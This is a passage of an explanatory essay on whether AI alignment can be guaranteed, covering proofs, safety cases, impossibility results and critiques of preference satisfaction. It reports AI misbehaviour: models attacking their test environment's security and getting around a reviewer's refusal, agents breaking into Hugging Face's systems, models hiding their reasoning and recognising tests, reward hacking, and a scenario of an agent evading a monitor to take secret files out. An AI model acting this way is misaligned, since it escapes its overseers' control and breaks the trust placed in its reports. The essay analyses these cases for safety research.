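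Four weeks doesn't reflect the full effort. The project covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, Signal's developers had already verified some of the code, and people contributed and reviewed work at key stages. DeepMind hasn't disclosed what it spent. Signal is also a favourable case, because cryptographers can say exactly what an eavesdropper must not learn. AI-written proofs can save a lot of labour where people already know what they want to prove, but they help much less with Dickson's examples, where the difficulty lies in the specification and the world model. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety.

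ARIA, a British government research funding agency, has shifted towards the part of the work that AI makes easier. It backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million and appointed Dalrymple to direct it. The programme first aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check other AI systems in fields such as transport and energy. In August 2024, t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* reported that gatekeepers were still purely hypothetical and that formal verification worked only on fairly small systems.

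By April 2025 the programme was funding nine teams to work on applications. One planned to use reinforcement learning to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the British power grid, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Grid operators had not adopted such methods because they lacked safety guarantees, so even a limited proof could be valuable there.

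Later that year Dalrymple called off the selection of a team for Technical Area 2, another strand of the programme. He explained in an interview (ARIA, 2025) that he wanted to widen the tools strand from controlling physical systems to verifying software, hardware and other things. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* now describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified work at high speed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page names cybersecurity as the field in which to show the toolkit's value, and lists Dalrymple as a technical adviser. Much of what defenders want to prove in cybersecurity is about software, so Dickson's objections have less force there than in biology.

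Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who joined Safeguarded AI as scientific lead in 2024, has been developing a design he calls Scientist AI. It would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It would consider many theories of how the world works, weigh each by its probability given the data, and estimate how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a neural network could approximate those probabilities, and they expect the approximation to become exact with enough training. But users would still not know how large the network's error is when they use it, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank guarantees that hold only in the limit below those with a stated error. *Human-AI Alignment*, a conference tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), allotted Bengio twenty minutes in December 2025 for "A Safety Argument for the Scientist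 AI". He does not appear to have a guarantee for a working system yet.

### The case for training, testing and trying again

Dalrymple has also become less worried about AI systems without proofs. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment research made no further progress, from 40–50% to 5–8%. Current models are more aligned than he had anticipated, and he is optimistic about using AI systems to oversee others.

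One reason for optimism is that language models are good at inferring preferences nobody has spelled out, which the King Midas problem made look very hard. A model asked for a high-protein dinner won't suggest cooking the cat, although nobody has given it a rule about cats. Models learn a great deal about what people value from the human text they train on, and further training gets them to act on it. In 2022 OpenAI found that raters preferred answers from a small model trained on human feedback to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger without that training.

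Another reason to test without proof is that developers get many attempts. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. Researchers can also practise on "model organisms", which are models studied in small, controlled settings where misbehaviour is easy to produce and measure.

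OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seem to support this view. In one set of tests, a model given a difficult hacking task could attack the surrounding security system instead of solving it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. When an automatic reviewer refused permission for a command, Sol tried to get around the refusal 5.3% of the time, and Astra never did. In simulations of coding work by OpenAI's staff, Astra set off about half as many serious misalignment warnings as Sol.

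The people who run this kind of work are more cautious than one would expect from the figures. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told the publication Transformer that researchers are still working on "easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to break down once models are far more capable than people. Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors.

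### Goal alignment and value alignment

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains why good results so far may not carry over. He divides alignment into two problems. Goal alignment is about whether an AI system tries to accomplish the goal someone gives it, which includes working out what the person means. Value alignment is about whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when it is in an unfamiliar situation or under attack. He admits the boundary is blurry, but thinks value alignment matters more in the long term.

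Not cooking the cat for dinner is mostly a matter of goal alignment. Value alignment was the issue in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to one limit, since they didn't try to manipulate anyone. But they took other actions outside the task and against the spirit of the values they had learned in other settings.

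He describes two ways developers now train for alignment. In the first, a judge, usually another AI system, compares a model's actions with a written specification or constitution and rewards those that fit. This works well on average but can fail in situations unlike those in training. In the second, developers give the model carefully chosen text, or steer it towards the better-behaved characters in the text it has already learned from. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model may learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

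Value alignment in Pachocki's sense would give an AI system honesty, integrity and "love for humanity" of its own, while Russell's machine would have no values apart from other people's preferences. Training a neural network to act as Russell's assistant would raise the same difficulty, though, because the training would have to carry over to situations it never covered. Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of when this happens, and he doubts researchers will find one soon without help from more powerful AI.

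He also expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, with AI systems doing more and more of the work of developing their successors. If he is right, developers may not get the many safe attempts that Garriga-Alonso counts on.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Without a theory of generalisation, developers have to monitor what their models do. OpenAI relies mainly on reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It tries to base rewards and penalties only on the results, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of that text. The method can catch only plans that the model writes out.

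Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring models' written reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The Information reported that a new technique for improving performance may have contributed, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this wasn't intentional.

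This makes Astra's perfect scores harder to interpret. In simulations of everyday use, Astra wrote 9.6% of the time that it seemed to be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra may never have attacked the security system because it has learned not to do such things, or because it recognised a trap, and either would produce the same score. The best way to tell which is true would be to read its reasoning, but that has become less reliable evidence.

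Testing caught the misalignment in GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, and no existing method of proof could have caught it. But GPT-6.1 was to follow a model that OpenAI had called its best aligned, so developers can't assume that each version will behave better than the last.

People also still catch mistakes during ordinary work. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention gives someone a chance to notice an agent doing something it shouldn't, but interventions will become rarer as agents improve.

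### How a safety case differs from a proof

Pachocki wants developers to build safety cases for more capable systems, and to scale only as far as their confidence in safety allows. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. He also wants companies' voluntary commitments to become mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

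If a proof's assumptions are true, its conclusion must be true. A safety case also has to argue for the assumptions, using whatever evidence is available. Its conclusion can be false even if all the evidence is accurate, so someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent work on its code for six months, and claims that the agent won't send secret files outside the company. In 3,000 tests where the agent could have sent one, it never tried. If the tests resemble real work, the company can be 95% confident that the agent would try less than once in a thousand opportunities. In separate trials, a monitor missed one attempt in a hundred. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one successful attempt per 100,000 opportunities.

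The multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues state the same condition for redundant parts in a machine. If two parts each fail at most one time in n, they fail together at most one time in n² only if their failures are independent. An agent that could recognise tests and disguise its reasoning might pass all 3,000 tests and then get past the monitor. The company could add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, such as a network gateway proven never to pass files from the machine that stores the secrets. The company would still have to check that the gateway in its server room matches the one in the proof, and that the agent has no other way to get the secrets out.

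## The case that no general guarantee of alignment is possible

The proofs and safety cases described so far each concern a particular machine, such as the robot on its track. Roman Yampolskiy denies that anyone can guarantee alignment in general. He has argued since 2020 that the problem of controlling AI is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case of it, and he has made a similar argument about monitoring AI. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), collects such results. Other researchers have reached pessimistic conclusions by calculating how much people and machines would have to communicate before they agreed, or by asking what happens when a machine pursues a slightly wrong objective very hard.

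### Rice's theorem and the universal checker

Rice's theorem is about what programs do, not how their code is written. Whether a program ever prints the letter X is a property of what it does, but the length of its code isn't. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* by assuming a judge function J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. A program is aligned if J returns "true" for its output on every input. Some programs pass and some fail, so the theorem applies, and no algorithm can sort all programs into those that comply and those that don't. The argument is strong because this would hold even if Russell had found out exactly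 what people want and written it down as J.

For the proof, suppose a company sells a checker, V, meant to work on any program for controlling the office robot. A programmer can then write a program that makes V wrong whatever it answers. The program runs V on its own code, which is possible because a program can contain instructions for reproducing itself. If V returns "aligned", the program melts down the filing cabinet. If V returns "misaligned", the program makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples and stops.

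Programs can cause the same problem without referring to the checker. A program might carry out a long calculation and melt down the cabinet when it finishes. To know whether the cabinet is safe, you have to know whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They claim to prove that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable" for AI systems general enough to carry out any computation, and propose letting agents with different goals keep each other in check. To try this out, they had language models debate ten ethical topics, with some agents assigned to provoke the rest, and found that open models changed their opinions more readily than proprietary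 ones. The debates don't test the theorem, and a model that is easily talked out of its opinion may be a poor check on the others.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is aligned. It doesn't show that perfect alignment is unattainable. A particular program can still be aligned, and sometimes this is obvious. For example, a program that only switches the robot off will never melt down the cabinet.

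### Building only what can be checked

Like Tegmark and Omohundro, Melo and colleagues therefore argue that developers should build only systems designed to be checkable. Developers would start with parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. The property Melo and colleagues most want is halting, which means always finishing after a finite number of steps.

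An ordinary neural network has this property because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input is L bits long, someone could run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and apply J to each output, so alignment is decidable. But for an input of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, this means about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases. Melo and colleagues mention a method that needs less computation, which checks whole regions of inputs that the network handles in the same way. They would rather run J on each output as it appears, without verifying the network, and replace anything J rejects with a default output that J is known to accept. The short program that checks commands to the robot on the track works this way.

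Somebody still has to write J, and every input must have an acceptable default. Staying still is a good default for a robot in an office, but a car on a motorway may have none.

Agents are harder, because they run a model in a loop. Each output can pass J while the loop as a whole never finishes, or does something that J would reject if it could judge all the steps together. Melo and colleagues would force the loop to end, either with a counter that stops the system after a set number of steps or with a utility function

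U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter works whatever the model is trying to do. The utility function works only if the trained model really does maximise it, which is the sort of thing the guarantee was supposed to establish. And a machine that always halts can do a lot of harm first. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable without making a system aligned, and that a decidable question may still take far too long to answer.

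Rice's theorem has little bearing on the systems people use today, because it assumes unlimited memory and every real computer has a finite number of possible states. Melo and colleagues reply that a checker would need to be a much larger computer than the one it was checking, and that a single megabit of memory already has 2^1,000,000 states. This is true, but it concerns how much computation checking takes, not whether checking is possible in principle. A language model that has to stop after a fixed number of words is already a program that always halts. Nobody can verify its answers because there are too many cases and there is no J.

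### What it costs to agree

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of communication and works out how many messages it takes. His framework has these parts:

- M tasks, each with an objective f that gives every possible state of the task a score between 0 and 1;
- N agents, some of them people and some of them AI systems;
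- D, the number of possible states in the largest task;
- ε, how far apart two agents' expected scores can be while still counting as agreement;
- δ, the overall probability that the agents fail to agree.

Each agent begins with its own prior over the states and some private information. The agents take turns announcing the score they expect, and revise their beliefs after each announcement. They agree on a task when, for any two agents i and k,

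Pr( |E_i[f] − E_k[f]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ_f

where E_i[f] is the score agent i expects, given everything it has learned, and δ_f is the chance of failure allowed for that task.

Nayebi first assumes that the agents are honest, reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. If agreement is expensive for them, he argues, then it can only be harder for real people and machines. He proves that such agents can always agree after a number of messages of order

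MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

"Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant multiplier. The first term is the number of messages the agents need to arrive at a common prior, about N²D for each task. The second is the number they need to agree once they share a prior. For one task, this is about N⁷ divided by the product of ε² and the square of the allowed chance of failure. If the total chance of failure is to stay below δ, each task is allowed only a δ/M chance, which multiplies the messages per task by M². Over all M tasks, this gives a factor of M³.

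Suppose one person and one robot have a single task, and its state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 100 drawers is full. D is then 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. With the multiplier set to one, the first term is about 5 × 10³⁰ messages. Sending that many at a billion messages a second would take about 160 trillion years. The second term, with ε and δ both at 0.1, adds only 1.28 million messages.

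Nearly all of the total therefore comes from starting with different priors. If the agents share a prior, the first term disappears and the number of states no longer matters. Assistance games assume that the person and the machine share a prior, which Nayebi counts as one of their limitations.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Since 5 × 10³⁰ is an upper bound, it shows that one procedure never needs more messages than this, but a better procedure might need far fewer. To show that agreement really is expensive, Nayebi needs lower bounds. The most general one covers every possible method of communicating, and says that for some objectives and priors the agents must exchange at least on the order of

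MN² log(1/ε)

bits. D doesn't appear in it. For 100 agents, 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, which is the size of a few photographs. This bound becomes prohibitive only when M or N is enormous. If every state of the world needed an objective of its own, M would be as large as D. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode "all human values", and calls this a no-free-lunch principle (it is separate from the theorem of that name about inferring values from behaviour).

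D appears again in a bound of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. If the person thinks there is a 70% chance that a drawer is full and the robot thinks 60%, their priors differ by 0.1 on "full" and 0.1 on "not full", so ν is 0.2. With that ν and 100 yes-or-no facts, the person and the robot would need about 10³⁰ bits. But this bound covers only methods in which the agents first establish a common prior in a particular way and no single bit of a message shifts the evidence by more than a fixed factor.

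All of these lower bounds are about the worst case. They show that agreement is this hard to reach for some objectives and priors, but not how often such cases come up. An office supply order is unlikely to be one of them. The bounds do rule out a general guarantee, because it would have to cover every case.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee alignment. Each task in the framework has one objective f, and the agents disagree because they have different beliefs about the state. To represent two colleagues who know all the facts but still want different things, the framework would need a separate objective for each, and combining those objectives is a problem for voting theory. Agents can also agree and all be wrong. The bounds describe how hard it is to reach consensus, so even an easily reached consensus wouldn't prove that anyone is better off.

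### Agents with limited computing power

Real agents can't calculate exact expectations, so Nayebi lets them estimate by sampling. Each agent draws possible states, scores them, and simulates what the others would conclude. The time this procedure needs grows exponentially with D, and even when the agents share a prior, it includes a term that is exponential in M², N⁷ and 1/(εδ)².

Nayebi gives an example with two agents, one task, a shared prior and very loose tolerances, with ε and δ both at one half. He also requires that an outside observer have difficulty telling the agents' messages from those of perfect reasoners. The number of sampling and scoring steps is then about 1 followed by 19 trillion zeros, while the universe has about 5 × 10⁷⁹ atoms. The last requirement is stricter than most people would ask of an office robot, but even without it, his formula gives a number with nearly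 37,000 digits. Both figures are again upper bounds. They show that this way of simulating perfect reasoners is hopeless, but people regularly reach agreement without it.

Nayebi does prove one lower bound for agents that sample in this way. If two agents' priors differ only by a small amount ν, they need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before they start talking. For example, if the priors differ only about a one-in-a-million event, the agents would have to draw about a million samples to have a good chance of seeing it once. Nayebi considers priors whose difference shrinks exponentially as D grows, which makes the number of samples exponential in D.

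An event that rare hardly affects an expected score between 0 and 1, so the agents could ignore it for most purposes, but not if it is a catastrophe. Nayebi infers that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", where reward hacking is earning a high score in a way nobody wanted. The bound supports a slightly weaker claim, that testing by sampling will leave some rare and dangerous states unexamined. Whether a machine reaches those states depends on what it is trying to do and how much of the world it can change.

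### When agreement is cheaper

Nayebi describes his own results as a reason for "cautious optimism". He mainly advises keeping the list of objectives short and looking for a small set of values that nearly everyone accepts and that would make a system safe. He proposes corrigibility, meaning that a machine doesn't resist correction or shutdown, as one such set. He would also concentrate on the states where mistakes would be most harmful instead of checking every state evenly. Sometimes it is enough for agents to agree on which action is best rather than on exact scores, or to tell each other only whether a score is high, medium or low, which doesn't raise the order of the upper bound.

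The structure of a task can make an even larger difference. If the 100 facts about the office fall into ten unrelated groups of ten, with a separate objective for each group, then M is 10 but D is only 1,024. The first term of the upper bound falls from 5 × 10³⁰ messages to about 41,000. The second term depends on M³, so it rises to 1.28 billion. That is a lot of messages for a person but very few for a computer. Somebody still has to show that the groups are unrelated, which they aren't if the robot can damage one drawer while filling another.

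### Pushing an imperfect objective too far

Both previous arguments would allow a developer to build a nearly aligned machine. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that near alignment may not be enough. Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. In the law's strong form, pushing the measure higher eventually makes things worse by the standard people really care about, possibly without limit.

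Maier and colleagues first argue that a trained model never perfectly satisfies even the objective its developers wrote down. They divide the shortfall into three errors:

total error = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best fit to its examples. Estimation error arises because the examples are only a sample of the world. A network trained on photographs of insects among leaves may learn to detect the leaves instead, and then fail to recognise an insect on a plate. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function. A network that stops training early sometimes does better on new cases than one that fits its examples perfectly, so optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues say that none of the three can be. But the total can't be negative,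 and in practice it won't be zero.

The written objective will also differ from what the developers intended, as the King Midas problem illustrates, so there is always a gap between what people want and what the machine does. Maier and colleagues then argue that unless someone can describe this gap mathematically, nobody can tell whether it is the kind that leads to disaster under strong optimisation.

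Suppose the office robot's objective is simply the number of paperclips, x, but the person also has to store them. Their true worth to her is

x − x²/(2c)

where c depends on how much space she has. The worth rises until x reaches c, then falls, and it is below zero once x passes 2c. The developers test the robot on batches of ten. If c is 1,000, a batch of ten is worth 9.95 to her, and if c is 10,000 it is worth 9.995. If she can judge a batch only to within a tenth of a paperclip, the tests can't distinguish the two cases, and the robot's objective looks perfect in both. Then the robot makes 5,000 paperclips. If c is 10,000 they are worth 3,750 to her, and if c is 1,000 they are worth minus 7,500.

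No amount of testing on batches of ten at that level of precision would have shown where the objective stops working. But the developers could have increased the batch size gradually. At 100 paperclips, the two cases give 95 and 99.5, a difference they could have detected long before the robot did any harm. The argument is therefore much stronger when the damage is sudden or irreversible, or when the machine prevents people from correcting it. Maier and colleagues expect the last of these, because they think capable agents under strong optimisation will tend to resist correction.

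They also assume more than a gap between the objective and what people want. If that gap is bounded, a small error can stay small however hard the machine optimises. Maier and colleagues say that the favourable conditions are narrow and that the strong form of Goodhart's law is "plausibly" the default. That is a judgement about which gaps are likely, and being unable to rule out a disaster does not show that one will happen. The argument also gives no estimate of how much optimisation today's systems can tolerate.

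They propose a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. But unless someone can locate the breaking point in advance, nobody can be sure that the limit lies below it. Russell's approach gives the machine a reason to hold back even when it doesn't know exactly where that point is. If the robot assigns equal probability to c being 1,000 or 10,000, it does best by making about 1,800 paperclips, which leaves the person better off in either case. But it can do this only if its prior includes the cost of storage.

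## The case against satisfying preferences

A machine that knew people's preferences perfectly and acted on them without error would avoid most of the difficulties described so far, but some critics think it would still be pursuing the wrong goal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that AI needs to be guided by more than people's choices. Preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning people have adjusted them to what they can get.

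### Six possible goals

Suppose a smoker tells her household assistant never to let her run out of cigarettes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things the assistant could aim at. If it follows her instructions, it may fill the garage with cigarettes. If it follows her intentions, it buys a packet whenever she runs low. If it follows the preferences her behaviour reveals, it does the same even if she keeps saying she wants to quit. An assistant that follows her informed preferences does what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. One that serves her interests does what is objectively best for her, which probably means helping her stop. Gabriel's last goal is values, meaning what the machine morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. An assistant with this goal might respect her choice to smoke but refuse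 to order cigarettes for her teenage son.

Gabriel objects to each of the first five. An AI that follows instructions can give people what they asked for but didn't want, as happened to King Midas. People can intend foolish or cruel things, and they choose badly because of addiction or ignorance. Better information removes some of these mistakes, but on David Hume's view of reason, someone can know all the facts, reason perfectly and still want to hurt himself or others. Knowing people's interests doesn't settle what to do when they clash, and stealing may be in a thief's interest. Gabriel prefers values, in the form of principles that combine the other goals. One such principle is that people may do as they like unless they harm someone else. He admits that this leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them.

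He places assistance games under revealed preferences, but Russell's definition is closer to informed preferences. A smoker who watched Russell's two films of her possible lives would see any lung cancer in them. Russell therefore has an answer to the point about ignorance, but not to Hume's point.

### Whether one utility function is enough

A broader attack on Russell's goal comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject four assumptions that they find throughout AI research:

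- people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes they prefer;
- any rational agent maximises its expected utility;
- a machine serving one person should satisfy her preferences;
- a machine serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

One objection to the idea that everyone has a utility function is that people can't always rank their options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not think them equally good. If she thought them equal, an extra pound a week in the second country would be enough to make her prefer it. It probably wouldn't be. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers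 are either equal or one is higher. A machine that assigned numbers anyway might steer her towards one country before she had made up her mind.

The usual defence of utility functions is that other people can exploit anyone whose ranking has gaps. Suppose she has a place in the democracy with a £1,000 grant. Someone offers to swap it for a place in the secure country, and she agrees because she has no preference between them. The same person then offers to swap that for a place in the democracy without the grant, and she agrees for the same reason. She is back where she started, but without the £1,000. She can prevent this by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this reply from Thornley and Petersen, who study rational choice, and conclude that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

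The reply works, but it leaves much of Russell's programme intact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily trade quality against cost when they buy groceries, and that a single reward function is fine for a machine confined to a job like that. For larger choices, the theory of assistance games would need to change, because Θ contains only reward functions, and no single reward function can represent a person with gaps in her ranking. One repair would be to represent her with many reward functions, one for each way of filling the gaps, and require the machine to leave her no worse off under any of them. Such a machine would often have to leave the decision to her, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want.

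They also argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. An assistant can guess whether someone will like another film if it knows she chose the last one because it was funny, but not if it knows only that she ranked it above two others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) likewise defines values as the criteria people choose by, excluding those that are only a means to something else. This dispute is partly verbal, because preferences in Russell's broad sense could include the reasons for a choice.

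### Preferences that the machine can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops the assumption that θ never changes. In its model, each action by the machine can change both the state of the world and the person's θ. Once her θ has changed, she may judge the same event differently.

One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more of them. The first one scores −100 because Bob hates it, and each later one scores 100 because he now wants them. Over two steps the scores cancel out. Over three or more, a machine that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen gets the highest total by converting him. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks add up rewards in much the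 same way.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the machine plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy will make the change whenever the long-run average reward after it is higher than the best the machine could get without it. Shortening the machine's plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait brings reward immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted machine will choose it even when a more far-sighted one might not.

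They then compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgment counts, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine makes her easier to please |
| The person at the end | The machine may do anything she will approve of afterwards |
| The person at the start | The machine holds her to preferences she might have outgrown |
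| The person as she would have become without the machine | The machine can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| The person at each moment, as long as the machine doesn't alter how her preferences develop | The machine can often do very little |
| The person now, with no thought for later | The machine chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
| The version of her that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose, and the machine may still lead her away from that version |
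| Every version of her that could come about | Often the machine can only do nothing |

The last objective requires that

E_θ(π) ≥ E_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

where E_θ(π) is the total reward that policy π is expected to bring, as judged by someone with preferences θ. This is the definition of provably beneficial, applied to every person she might become. The proof of benefit is immediate, because the machine considers only policies that meet the condition. But Bob as he is now would object to any policy that showed him conspiracy theories, so the machine has to leave him alone. The condition also assumes that designers know every θ, how each changes, and what would happen if the machine did nothing.

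Russell can reply that preferences, as he defines them, cover the whole future. Bob can compare a film of his life as a conspiracy theorist with a film of the life he has now, and he would reject the first, so a machine that respects his preferences won't convert him. This answers the objection when a person's present preferences are a good guide. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he gets the machine, it may work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that followed his present ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable. Russell's reply doesn't resolve this case, because someone still has to decide whether to judge the films by Derek's preferences now or by those he would have as a poet.

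More mathematics won't settle this, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can also describe influence that looks desirable. For example, the conspiracy theories could be replaced with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that an objective of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

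Russell lists two very important open problems: how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and how to make sure that machines have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that a person who has had a life of misfortune may accept deprivation more easily than someone who grew up in comfort. A woman who never had a chance of schooling may not want any. A machine that brings her a little more of what she already has could be provably beneficial by her own preferences and still leave her without schooling.

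If she doesn't want schooling because she can't picture the life it would lead to, the two films help. But if hardship has changed what she cares about, or has convinced her that people like her deserve no more, she could watch both films and still choose the poorer life. Russell's slides list adaptive preferences among the features of real people but don't propose a remedy.

A machine that served her interests would get her into school whatever she said. Gabriel notes that measures of well-being based on basic human capabilities have won some agreement across cultures, so the machine wouldn't have to impose one designer's values. But a machine that discounts preferences formed in poverty will overrule poor people more often than rich ones. A machine could instead give her more options and let her choose. Russell reports that an assistant that knows nothing about a person's preferences will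 still take "empowering" actions, which expand what that person can do. Opening a school nearby would be one such action, though it wouldn't help her if she never went.

### Malicious and envious preferences

Two colleagues, Ann and Ben, share a supply cupboard. Ann's reward is a, the number of items she gets. Ben gets b items, but he resents Ann so much that his reward is b − 2a. The robot can make 50 items for each of them, or 45 for Ben and none for Ann. Equal shares give a total reward of 50 + (50 − 100) = 0, and the other option gives 45. If the robot maximizes the total, it gives Ann nothing because Ben resents what she gets.

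In his slides, Russell proposes to "zero out" preferences of this kind, including sadism, pride and envy. The robot would then treat Ben's reward as b. Equal shares would come to 100, and Ann would get her supplies.

This answers the objection, but it changes what designers can prove. By his own preferences, Ben is at zero without the robot, when nobody has any supplies, and at −50 with it. The robot leaves him worse off, so it isn't provably beneficial by the original definition. Designers could prove that it benefits everyone if they counted only preferences that aren't malicious, but they would be relying on a moral judgment that they didn't get from preferences. Few people would object to that judgment, but Russell wanted to avoid having engineers install values.

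The rule is also hard to apply. A worker who resents a colleague's higher pay may be envious or may think the difference is unjust, and the same negative number could represent either. Some harmful preferences aren't malicious. Gabriel mentions people's beliefs about other people's sexuality, and someone who wants to control his neighbours' private lives may think it would do them good. Russell lists positional goods, which people value for how they compare with what others have, as another open problem. For example, only one person can have the biggest office in the building, but someone can want it without wishing anyone ill.

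### Roles, norms and legal interpretation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold each AI system to standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance. It wouldn't presume to know what its user wants, and it would leave hard choices to her, let her values develop without manipulating her, and refuse to harm others on her behalf. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it themselves, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

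This approach deals directly with Ben's case, because a good assistant doesn't help people spite their colleagues. It helps less with Bob's case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an assistant should let a person's values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but the original difficulty was deciding which ways are acceptable.

They also suggest leaving gaps in the machine's ranking of outcomes. A machine that adds up rewards over everything its user asks for has a reason to talk her into easier requests. They would have it compare two outcomes only when the user makes the same requests in the same order in both, so that it has no preference about what she asks for next. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

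Law offers a model for applying standards whose meaning isn't obvious in advance. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026, first written in 2024) compares AI models to judges. A judge starts from a written rule, looks at how earlier courts applied it, and extends the pattern to the new case. If more than one extension fits, she chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy, and her reasons guide later judges. Caputo connects this with two ways of training AI, one based on written principles and the other on decided cases. A rule that an assistant must never help anyone deceive another person seems clear until a user asks for help with a surprise party. A decided case could settle whether the rule forbids that.

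### Whether these alternatives allow a proof

Some standards are precise enough to serve as specifications. Engineers can try to prove that a car always stops at red lights, just as they can prove that the office robot never reaches the filing cabinet. Nobody has defined manipulation precisely enough to prove that an assistant never manipulates anyone. Judges interpret rules partly because the wording doesn't decide every case, so two judges may reach opposite decisions without either making an error that a proof checker could find.

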